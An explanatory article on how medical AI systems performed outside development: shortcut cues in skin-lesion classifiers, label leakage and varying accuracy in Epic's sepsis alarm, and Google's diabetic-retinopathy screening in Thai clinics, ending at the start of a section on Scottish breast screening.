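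In a paired test, each lesion serves as its own control. Both photographs show the same mole, with the same diagnosis, and the suspected cue is the only intended difference. If the output changes consistently, the model depends on that cue. The photographs will also differ slightly in angle and focus, but those differences should raise scores about as often as they lower them, so they are unlikely to explain 41 extra false alarms.

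If a harmless change to the skin, such as a pen mark, changes the model's score, the model is responding to something it should ignore, whatever the lesion turns out to be. A hospital could therefore run a paired test on new patients without waiting for biopsy results. It would need the diagnoses only to work out how many errors result.

The main limitation is that somebody has to suspect a cue before testing for it. Winkler and colleagues tested ink, but a classifier that passed their test could still depend on hair, rulers or lighting. The audit steps described by Liu and colleagues include adversarial testing, a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, but an auditor still has to decide what to try.

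### Using a second network to look for cues

Alex DeGrave, who also led the study of shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors, worked on a way to find the cues a classifier uses without listing them in advance. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, used counterfactual images, which are pictures altered so that a classifier gives a different answer. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. Winkler's inked moles were in effect counterfactuals made by hand, but in this study a generator network altered the images, and dermatologists then described the changes.

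They examined five classifiers:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic model whose developers had claimed "dermatologist-level" performance.
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic model with a later version approved for use in Europe.
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps available to the public.
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller reconstruction of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition.

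The selection depended partly on which models the researchers could get. Several developers declined to share theirs, and ModelDerm's developers withheld the latest version because they planned to commercialise it.

To see how the generator works, let f be the classifier, which gives each image x a score between 0 and 1. The researchers divided this range into ten equal bins, numbered 0 to 9, and trained a generator G to alter x so that its score would land in a chosen bin c. Training pushed the generator towards three goals:

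1. G(x, c) should look like a real photograph. Another network, the discriminator, tried to tell generated images from real ones.
2. f(G(x, c)) should be close to c/10 + 0.05, the middle of the chosen bin.
3. If the original image was in bin c, then G(G(x, c′), c) should be close to x. In other words, changing an image and then changing it back should roughly restore the original, which discourages unnecessary alterations.

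The researchers lowered the weight of the third goal from 100 to 3 because they wanted changes large enough for a person to see.

An earlier version of the technique could wrongly suggest that a classifier used a feature it ignored. Its discriminator compared generated images with real images that had received a similar score, so the generator could learn to add anything that tended to accompany melanoma. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a classifier on images without dots, then put a red dot on every melanoma in the generator's training data. The old version altered the dot, wrongly implying that the classifier used it. The new version, whose discriminator compared generated images with real images of any score, left the dot unchanged.

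For each original image, the generator made one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. The researchers used 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary clinical photographs, after discarding images with visible flaws or the wrong classification. Two dermatologists independently compared the pairs without knowing which version was which. They said which image looked more like melanoma and described the differences, first in their own words and later using a list compiled from those answers.

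| Difference | Effect on the classifiers | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except in ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Recognised sign |
| Irregular pigment network in the lesion | Towards melanoma in three classifiers, on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Either direction, depending on the classifier | May reflect age or sun exposure, but absent from diagnostic guidelines |
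| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma in clinical photographs | May indicate the part of the body |
| More prominent skin grooves | Towards benign in Scanoma and ModelDerm | May indicate age, sun exposure or the part of the body |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Either direction, depending on the classifier | Probably an effect of lighting or colour balance |

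Darkness of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, so these models had learned a medically relevant feature. Some of their mistakes were reasonable. Scanoma wrongly flagged one benign lesion that was dark and had an irregular pigment network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it. In another false alarm, however, Scanoma's result was partly due to the absence of prominent grooves in the surrounding skin.

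Scanoma best matched dermatologists' judgments of which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma.

The researchers then ran a paired test on one of the cues they had found, changing only the colour of all 20,260 images in their dermoscopic collection. A pinker tint lowered DeepDerm's scores and raised Scanoma's, as expected from the counterfactuals. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be enough to reverse the result for a lesion near the threshold. Digital cameras make similar colour adjustments automatically through white balancing.

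Colour was the only cue they tested this way, because existing software could not reliably add or remove most of the others without changing something else. The evidence for hair and skin grooves therefore comes only from the generated images and the dermatologists' descriptions. How often the dermatologists noticed a cue is a rough guide to its influence, since a subtle change can affect a score a lot.

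The team had first tried three kinds of saliency map and learned little except that the classifier may focus on the lesion. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), Su-In Lee, one of the study's leaders, explained that colours and textures in skin images can overlap, whereas a saliency map shows only which regions mattered. Winkler and colleagues' heat maps highlighted the ink, which was confined to one part of the picture, but a pink tint covers the whole image, so there is no specific region to highlight.

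Counterfactual images reduce the need to guess which cue a classifier uses, but a person still has to notice what changed and be able to describe it. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that their method gives little information about features, such as patches, that rarely appear in the images examined. The method could therefore miss a shortcut based on an uncommon kind of mark.

### Tests of skin classifiers in 2026

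Elizabeth Zhang and colleagues at Northwestern University tested ten publicly available apps on photographs of 193 lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. They set targets of at least 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity for cancerous and precancerous lesions. Sensitivity ranged from 42.2% to 96.4% and specificity from 0% to 80.0%, according to HealthDay's *Mobile Apps Rarely Meet Thresholds for Identifying Skin Lesions* (2026). Two apps met the sensitivity target and one met the specificity target, but none met both.

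One app missed all 20 melanomas in the study, according to International Business Times' *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test*. The two apps that met the sensitivity target did so by labelling nearly every photograph as concerning. Trained clinic staff took the photographs, so the apps may do worse with pictures that people take at home. The researchers did not name the apps, and their results do not show which cues misled them.

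Products intended for clinics have done better on sensitivity. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) describes a study of DERM+ by its developer, Skin Analytics, in which the device analysed 992 images of lesions that doctors had already selected for biopsy. It detected 118 of 126 melanomas (93.7%) and cleared about 117 of 479 harmless lesions (24.4%). The specificity might be higher among ordinary moles, because doctors had found all of these harmless lesions suspicious enough to biopsy. The same caution applies to the apps' figures, because that study also used only biopsied lesions.

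A Mayo Clinic study of another tool, the DEXI score, reported 93.7% sensitivity and 75% specificity for skin cancer in 261 lesions, only 14 of which were melanomas. HealthDay's *AI Tool Trained on Dermoscopy Images Helps ID Skin Cancer* (2026) quotes a researcher saying that the team had identified the threshold in this study. Testing a threshold on the same patients used to choose it usually overstates accuracy somewhat. The researchers said the tool needed further validation.

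The most favourable evidence comes from two hospital sites that let an AI device discharge patients without a clinician's review. The device first checked that each image was dermoscopic and of adequate quality, then discharged patients whose lesions it classified as benign and sent high-risk cases to a dermatologist. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports that 8,391 patients went through this pathway, and that the device discharged 31% at one site and 25% at the other after exclusions. False negatives were rare, and the researchers found no adverse outcomes in the follow-up available. However, discharged patients do not normally have a biopsy, so a missed melanoma might be found only if the patient returned.

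These reports give no accuracy figures by skin tone, and patients with darker skin were under-represented in the study of ten apps, but there is reason to expect accuracy to differ. In the clinical photographs studied by DeGrave and colleagues, darker surrounding skin made the classifiers more likely to predict melanoma. The effect was most noticeable in SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. All five classifiers also performed poorly on a separate set of 282 biopsy-confirmed images that included many patients with dark skin, although that set also contained unusual diagnoses.

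The researchers could not tell from the generated images whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone itself or to shadows and exposure, and they considered both possibilities concerning. Camera designs often favour accurate colour in light skin over dark skin, so a classifier sensitive to colour balance could make more errors on dark skin even if it does not respond to skin tone directly.

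## The Epic Sepsis Model: a hospital alarm evaluated after it was in use

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm for sepsis, before outside researchers had properly tested it. The model seems to have learned from signs of doctors' suspicion in electronic hospital records. When a doctor orders a blood test or starts an antibiotic, the record shows that the doctor suspected something, just as a pen mark around a mole does in a photograph.

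Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Doctors need to start treatment with antibiotics and intravenous fluids quickly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an association between each hour's delay in treatment and a 4% increase in mortality. The early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, often have other causes in hospital patients, so hospitals have turned to software that checks every patient's record and alerts staff when the risk looks high.

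Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic records, held 41.3% of the American inpatient market in 2025 (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*). It trains its prediction models on data from a few hospitals and then offers them to its other customers, so a hospital that already used Epic's records could get a sepsis alarm without building one. Epic released the first version of the alarm in 2018, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

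Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input x by a fixed weight b, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ)).

Training picks the weights that best fit past cases, and a penalty keeps them small so that the model relies less on chance patterns. The inputs include the patient's age, laboratory results and medicines, such as antibiotics. Hospital staff see a score from 0 to 100, which the software updates every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

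### The first large test at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested version 1 at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had played no part in its development. The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Using the model's scores from before the onset of sepsis, the researchers found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Andrew Wong is the first author of both this study and the 2026 one.

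The table shows the model's results at a threshold of 6. The researchers reported the totals, the number of missed cases, and the number of alerts. The other figures follow by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. A patient with sepsis was only about twice as likely to set off an alert as a patient without it (33% against 17%).

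The model was less useful than the 843 cases it caught suggest, because doctors were already treating most of those patients. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. To find them, staff would have had to respond to 6,971 flagged hospitalisations, or about 38 for each patient. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that if staff had reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, they would have needed to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

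Epic disputed the conclusions. It told reporters that the system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. It also objected that the Michigan researchers had set a low threshold. The company said in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher threshold would produce fewer false positives and suit attending physicians and nurses.

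The point about the threshold is partly fair, because a higher threshold would have caused fewer false alarms. But the model would then have missed even more than the 67% of cases it missed at 6, and its AUROC would have been the same. The researchers' choice of 6 was also not unusual, since Michigan's own hospital committee had chosen it for alerts and it is within the range that Epic recommended.

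A better explanation for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures is that the two sides counted different patients as having sepsis. No single test identifies sepsis, so researchers have to define it from patient records. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team says Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

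The definition of sepsis can make a large difference to the measured AUROC. Dutta and colleagues later tested version 2 of the model on one group of patients using three standard definitions, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. They also cite a study by Cull and colleagues that defined sepsis by diagnostic codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, the top of Epic's range. So Epic's figure may have been accurate but measured something that matters less to hospitals.

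### How the model drew on doctors' suspicion

Suppose a nurse notices at 2:00 that a patient is feverish and confused. A doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood tests at 2:15 and antibiotics at 2:30. Antibiotics are among the model's inputs, so its next score passes the alert threshold. At 3:30 a laboratory result shows that the patient's kidneys are failing, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A test that includes every score before 3:30 would count this as an hour's warning from the model, although the doctor already suspected sepsis before the alert.

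Researchers call this label leakage, which means that the inputs contain information that is there because someone already knew or suspected the answer. An antibiotic order is the same kind of shortcut as ink beside a mole. Like a chest drain, it is part of ordinary care in every hospital, so external validation would not expose it.

Kamran and colleagues tested for leakage by taking the highest score in each hospitalisation up to a certain moment, then moving that moment earlier. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They treated four kinds of order as signs that a doctor might have recognised sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (which looks for bacteria in the blood) and a measurement of lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these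 orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay, including after sepsis began | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the order for a blood culture | 0.53 | 5.9% | not given |
| Before the first of any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The impressive result in the first row includes credit for identifying patients whose sepsis was already established. The second row uses the standard test for a sepsis model, and its result agrees with the 2021 result. The last row comes closest to measuring what matters to a hospital, whether the alarm can identify patients whom nobody has yet begun to treat or investigate. At Michigan it could not. Its PPV of 5% was about the same as the overall rate of sepsis, so an alert at that stage was hardly more useful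 to a doctor than choosing a patient at random.

Leakage does not explain all of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model because less is known about the patient. Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when the first of the four orders came, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. The method may also contribute to the fall, since a shorter record gives a patient fewer chances of a high maximum score.

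To separate these effects, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. More than half of the Epic model's loss might therefore have occurred without any leakage. The remaining 0.06 is the better estimate of how much Epic's model depended on the doctors. This is decent evidence of leakage, but it is less dramatic than the table suggests and comes from one hospital.

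The results for individual orders also suggest that the model's scores reflected doctors' own suspicion of sepsis. Leaving out scores after the order for fluids barely changed the model's performance (0.61), while leaving out scores after the order for a blood culture lowered it the most (0.53). Doctors tend to order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so a model that relied on their suspicion should perform worst without the scores that follow that order.

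The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that data of this kind can make a model very accurate but may enter the record too late to help clinicians start treatment sooner.

The alarm's timing was also poor at two public emergency departments in Houston. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits there during 2023, when the alarm was in use. Among the 2,253 visits with both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was 0 minutes.

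The reported sensitivity for sepsis within six hours after an alert is 14.7%, with a PPV of 7.6%. This sensitivity overstates how often the alarm gave a timely warning. It is 550 correct alerts divided by 3,730 cases, which exclude 1,703 patients who had both sepsis and an alert, but at the wrong time. With those patients included, the alarm gave a timely warning in 550 of 5,433 cases, or 10%.

### Different results in different hospitals

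In 2023, Lyons and colleagues investigated why version 1 seemed to work better in some places than others. They studied more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Patel and colleagues later obtained the figures for each hospital from Lyons's team.

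| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |

All nine hospitals belonged to one network, but the model was moderately good in several of them and close to useless in the two with the most sepsis. A higher rate of sepsis does not by itself lower the AUROC, so the likely cause is the kind of patient those two hospitals treat. When most patients are seriously ill, those without sepsis also have abnormal blood tests and vital signs, so they are harder for the model to distinguish from patients with sepsis.

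Patel and colleagues combined the published AUROCs for version 1 in a meta-analysis and got 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. The whole interval is below the range that Epic had reported. The analysis covers 922,754 encounters, but they come from only two sources, with nine of the 11 sets of results from Lyons's network and the other two from Michigan. The two Michigan studies cover overlapping periods at the same hospital, so the analysis probably counts many hospitalisations twice. It also leaves out the more favourable result from Cull and colleagues. Patel and colleagues themselves point out that results varied so much between hospitals that the average is a poor guide to how the model would do at any particular one.

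A sepsis model can stay accurate at new sites. Duke Health in North Carolina developed a model called Sepsis Watch. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that it kept its accuracy at four new sites in a community health system. Its reported accuracy is also generally higher than that of Epic's newer model, according to the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues. This comparison is rough because the patients and sepsis rates differ between studies.

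### What improved in version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds together many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Unlike a weighted sum, it can easily learn that a sign matters only in combination with another. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it.

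The 2026 study tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had first adjusted the model to their own data. To compare the sites, the researchers used the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
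| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Median warning before sepsis (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| AUROC before clinicians recognised sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and threshold. The researchers ran version 1 silently on the same patients, and its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84, with a PPV of 0.07 to 0.14 at the same sensitivity. Comparing the versions on the same patients is fairer than comparing version 2's AUROC of 0.82 at Michigan with the 0.63 from 2021, because the earlier study used a different definition of sepsis and only included patients admitted to the hospital.

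Given Kamran's findings, the last row matters most. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Version 2 therefore seems to depend much less on doctors already suspecting sepsis, although medicines are still among its inputs.

Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's test on version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, with mostly similar results. They had trained the model on about 250,000 past encounters from that system and then ran it silently on 198,494 new ones, so its alerts could not have influenced the doctors. Ending the evaluation at the order for blood cultures or antibiotics made little or no difference, but ending it at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75.

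The researchers concluded that performance did not degrade significantly before clinical recognition, but that is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. In Kamran's data, lactate was the first of the four orders in 47% of the sepsis cases, so a lactate order is often the earliest sign that a doctor is worried. However, a measure of precision, which depends on how common sepsis is, rose in the same analysis. Restricting the scores probably also changed which patients were compared, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

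### Why most alerts were still false

A PPV of 13% at Michigan may look low for a model with an AUROC of 0.82, but it follows from the other figures. Of 10,000 encounters there, 4.1%, or 410, would involve sepsis, and 9,590 would not. With a sensitivity of 0.60, the model flags 246 of the 410. With a specificity of 0.83, it wrongly flags 17% of the 9,590, or about 1,630. The PPV is therefore

246 / (246 + 1,630) = 13%.

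At Michigan, the model raised almost seven false alarms for every correct one, mainly because far more patients did not have sepsis than did. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth, but the model's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that were correct, was higher there because the false-positive rate was only 4%. With Michigan's false-positive rate, MetroHealth's PPV would have been about 6%.

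Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of around 60% might reasonably balance useful alerts against alert fatigue, the tendency of staff to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. None of the four sites came close to 60%. At Mass General Brigham, the PPV never rose above 50%, even at thresholds so high that few patients reached them.

Another problem is that the same threshold can give different sensitivity at different hospitals. A threshold of 14 at Michigan gave the same sensitivity as a threshold of 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have had fewer false alarms but caught less than 60% of its sepsis cases.

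The 60% figure also excludes some patients. In the first hour, version 2 gives erratic scores for patients who have not yet had a blood count, so Epic advises hospitals to disregard those scores. The researchers therefore excluded patients whose sepsis began in that period. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases. The model flagged 60% of the remaining 69.9%, or about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis cases. Some of the excluded patients were probably obviously ill when they arrived, so an alarm might not have helped them much.

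### Easy patients in the comparison

The differences in AUROC between the four sites may be due more to the patients than to the model. Wong and colleagues suggest that version 2 identifies sepsis better when it begins before a patient reaches hospital than when it develops during a long and complicated stay. At Emory, 71.5% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan.

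The AUROC also depends on the patients without sepsis. Half of the patients at MetroHealth and Emory left within about five hours, so many had presumably come to the emergency department with something minor. A model can easily give a patient with a sprained ankle a lower score than a patient with sepsis from pneumonia, and every pair ranked correctly in this way raises the AUROC.

This effect was large at Mass General Brigham, where about 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Only 374 of those 135,163 visits met the Sepsis-3 definition. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The lower figure is more relevant to a ward doctor, who has to choose among patients who are all fairly ill. The pooled pneumonia test of Zech and colleagues had the same weakness.

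### Scoring each patient or each prediction

A sepsis model may produce several hundred predictions for each patient, compared with one per image for an X-ray model, so researchers have to decide how to turn them into one measure of accuracy.

Researchers usually evaluate a sepsis model once per patient, using its highest score before sepsis began or, if the patient never developed sepsis, its highest score of the whole stay. They can instead evaluate each prediction separately, by checking whether sepsis followed within a fixed period, such as eight hours.

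Imagine a patient who develops sepsis 48 hours after arrival, with one score an hour. The first ten scores are above the threshold, the next 36 are below it, and the last two are above it again. Patient-level scoring looks at the highest score shortly before the sepsis and counts one success. Prediction-level scoring with an eight-hour window counts 48 separate results:

| | Sepsis within eight hours | No sepsis within eight hours |
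|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 2 | 10 |
| Below the threshold | 6 | 30 |

Now the sensitivity is 2 of 8, or 25%, and the PPV is 2 of 12, or 17%. This second description is closer to the experience of a nurse who answered the first ten alerts and found nothing.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, applied both methods to version 2 at three hospitals near Boston. They had 31,951 hospitalisations, of which 1,049 involved sepsis, and the model ran silently. At a threshold of 25, the results were:

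| | Each patient once | Every prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level AUROC is biased. To pick the right score for a patient with sepsis, researchers have to know when the sepsis began, which nobody knows at the bedside. In this study, the researchers used those patients' scores from the last eight hours before onset, so any earlier false alarms were not counted. Patients without sepsis also had few opportunities to set off a false alarm, because they stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis.

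Hospitals often mute the alarm for several hours after it sounds, to spare the staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the prediction-level AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They attribute the drop to the fact that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, and the muting that follows blocks the alert closer to onset.

Other researchers who scored every prediction got much better results for version 2, so the 0.62 should not be taken as its true accuracy. The AUROC was 0.84 with an eight-hour window at Mass General Brigham, and 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour window at the four sites in the 2026 study. One likely reason for the lower score is that the Boston hospitals used the general version of the model, without retraining it on their own patients. Another is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each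 hour after admission and averaged them, so the model's score could not benefit from sepsis being more common soon after arrival.

The low PPV is more consistent. In the 2026 study, only 2% to 4% of predictions above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours, so staff would have to look into 24 to 69 of them to find one case. Counting sepsis at any time during the stay lowered that number to between 4 and 8. Version 2 may therefore be reasonable for listing patients to watch more closely, but much less so for interrupting a doctor with an urgent alert.

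### Whether patients did better

None of these accuracy figures show whether the alarm saves lives. Cull and colleagues compared patients before and after one hospital introduced version 1 and reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis afterward. Dutta and colleagues describe this as the only study to show a possible improvement in outcomes with Epic's model, but they have doubts about it. Cull's team identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that is trying to find sepsis will probably diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if nobody's treatment changes. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the model.

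An alarm's accuracy is also harder to measure once the alarm is in use. Under the Sepsis-3 definition in the 2026 study, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a doctor has ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, and the alert may then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think it was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when version 2 replaced version 1.

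The same definition also excludes patients whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated. If the model had flagged one of them, the study would have counted the alert as a false alarm, even though these are the patients an early warning could have helped most.

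## Screening models in new clinics and on changed equipment

Hospitals had to set Epic's sepsis alarm at different thresholds to catch the same share of cases. Screening programmes have a similar problem on a larger scale. They test people without symptoms, most of whom are healthy, so a modest rise in the false-alarm rate can send thousands of them for unnecessary tests. Google's eye-screening system had problems when it was introduced in clinics in Thailand. In Scotland, researchers tested a breast-screening product on past mammograms and found that it flagged about three times as many women after the X-ray machines received new software.

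### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina, can cause blindness unless doctors catch it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes at check-ups and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the results could take ten weeks. Google's AI system had shown more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

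The earlier tests had included Thai patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The test was more demanding than most because its images came from the kind of patients the system would later screen. But it used only gradable images, meaning those clear enough to support a diagnosis, and working clinics also produce ungradable ones.

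*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines how nurses used the system at 11 clinics. Over eight months, the team regularly visited the clinics, watched the screening and interviewed the nurses (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Observation and interviews can reveal problems that never enter an accuracy calculation, such as a patient going home without a result, but they can't measure sensitivity, which was left to a separate study running at the same time.

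Google's screening system for diabetic retinopathy rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39%. Google designed the system to refuse any image below a set quality, since a blur or dark area might hide signs of disease. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, so many images fell below that standard.

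Suppose 1,000 patients come for screening, 100 of them have disease that threatens their sight, and the system rejects the images of 20% of patients both with and without the disease. With a sensitivity of 91% on the rest, it detects 73 of the 100 and misses 7. The other 20 get no result. If the clinic refers everyone without a result to a specialist, those 20 may still get a diagnosis, but 180 people without the disease also have to see the specialist. A test that uses only gradable images would measure the 91% sensitivity but leave out the patients who got no result.

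At first, the study automatically referred patients whose images were rejected. They had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses believed that the rejected images showed healthy eyes and that the appointments were pointless, and they lost time retaking or editing pictures. During the study, the team kept the same model but changed the rule so that eye specialists first reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's medical records. Beede writes that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety.

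Slow internet connections also caused delays, because the system sent each image to a remote server for analysis. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that staff had screened only ten in the first two hours. Clinics in the study saw 30 to 200 patients on a screening day, according to *AI-enhanced rapid diagnostic testing platform for mass opisthorchiasis screening*. At ten patients every two hours, a clinic with 100 patients would need 20 hours.

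Clinics outside Thailand also produce poor images. The Hospitalist reports an American study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics had a photographer trained in eye images, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. The two groups of patients also differed, so training may not explain the whole gap.

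### Whether the eye-screening system worked

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reported the accuracy of the system in 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. Regional retina specialists also read every image as a safeguard. The researchers compared both sets of readings with the verdicts of a separate group of specialists, and obtained these results for sight-threatening disease:

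| | Deep-learning system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| PPV | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The system detected more of the dangerous cases than the specialists did, with about the same rate of false alarms. It therefore remained accurate in ordinary clinics, despite the problems Beede's team saw there. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, including those with ungradable images or poor eyesight as well as those with suspected disease.

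These results don't establish that patients kept more of their sight. In their commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) called several of the expected benefits "implied but unproven", including that patients given an immediate result would be more likely to attend their referral. They also pointed out that a faster diagnosis helps only if the local health service has room to treat the patient. The graders in Thailand's national programme are not retina specialists, so a clinic that paired the system with them might get different results.

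Use of the system has grown since then. The Nation Thailand's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* reports that more than 600,000 patients have been screened worldwide. Google plans about a million screenings in Thailand over ten years with a licensing partner, Perceptra. These adoption figures give little information about how many images the system now rejects or what happens to the patients it refers.

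### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

In British breast screening, two people read each woman's mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and a third settles disagreements. The service then recalls women with suspicious findings for further tests. Researchers in Aberdeen studied how Mia, a commercial AI product with European approval, would have performed on mammograms from NHS Grampian, the region's health service. Mia gives each woman a score between 0 and 1, and its manufacturer, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set the threshold for recall at 0.1117.

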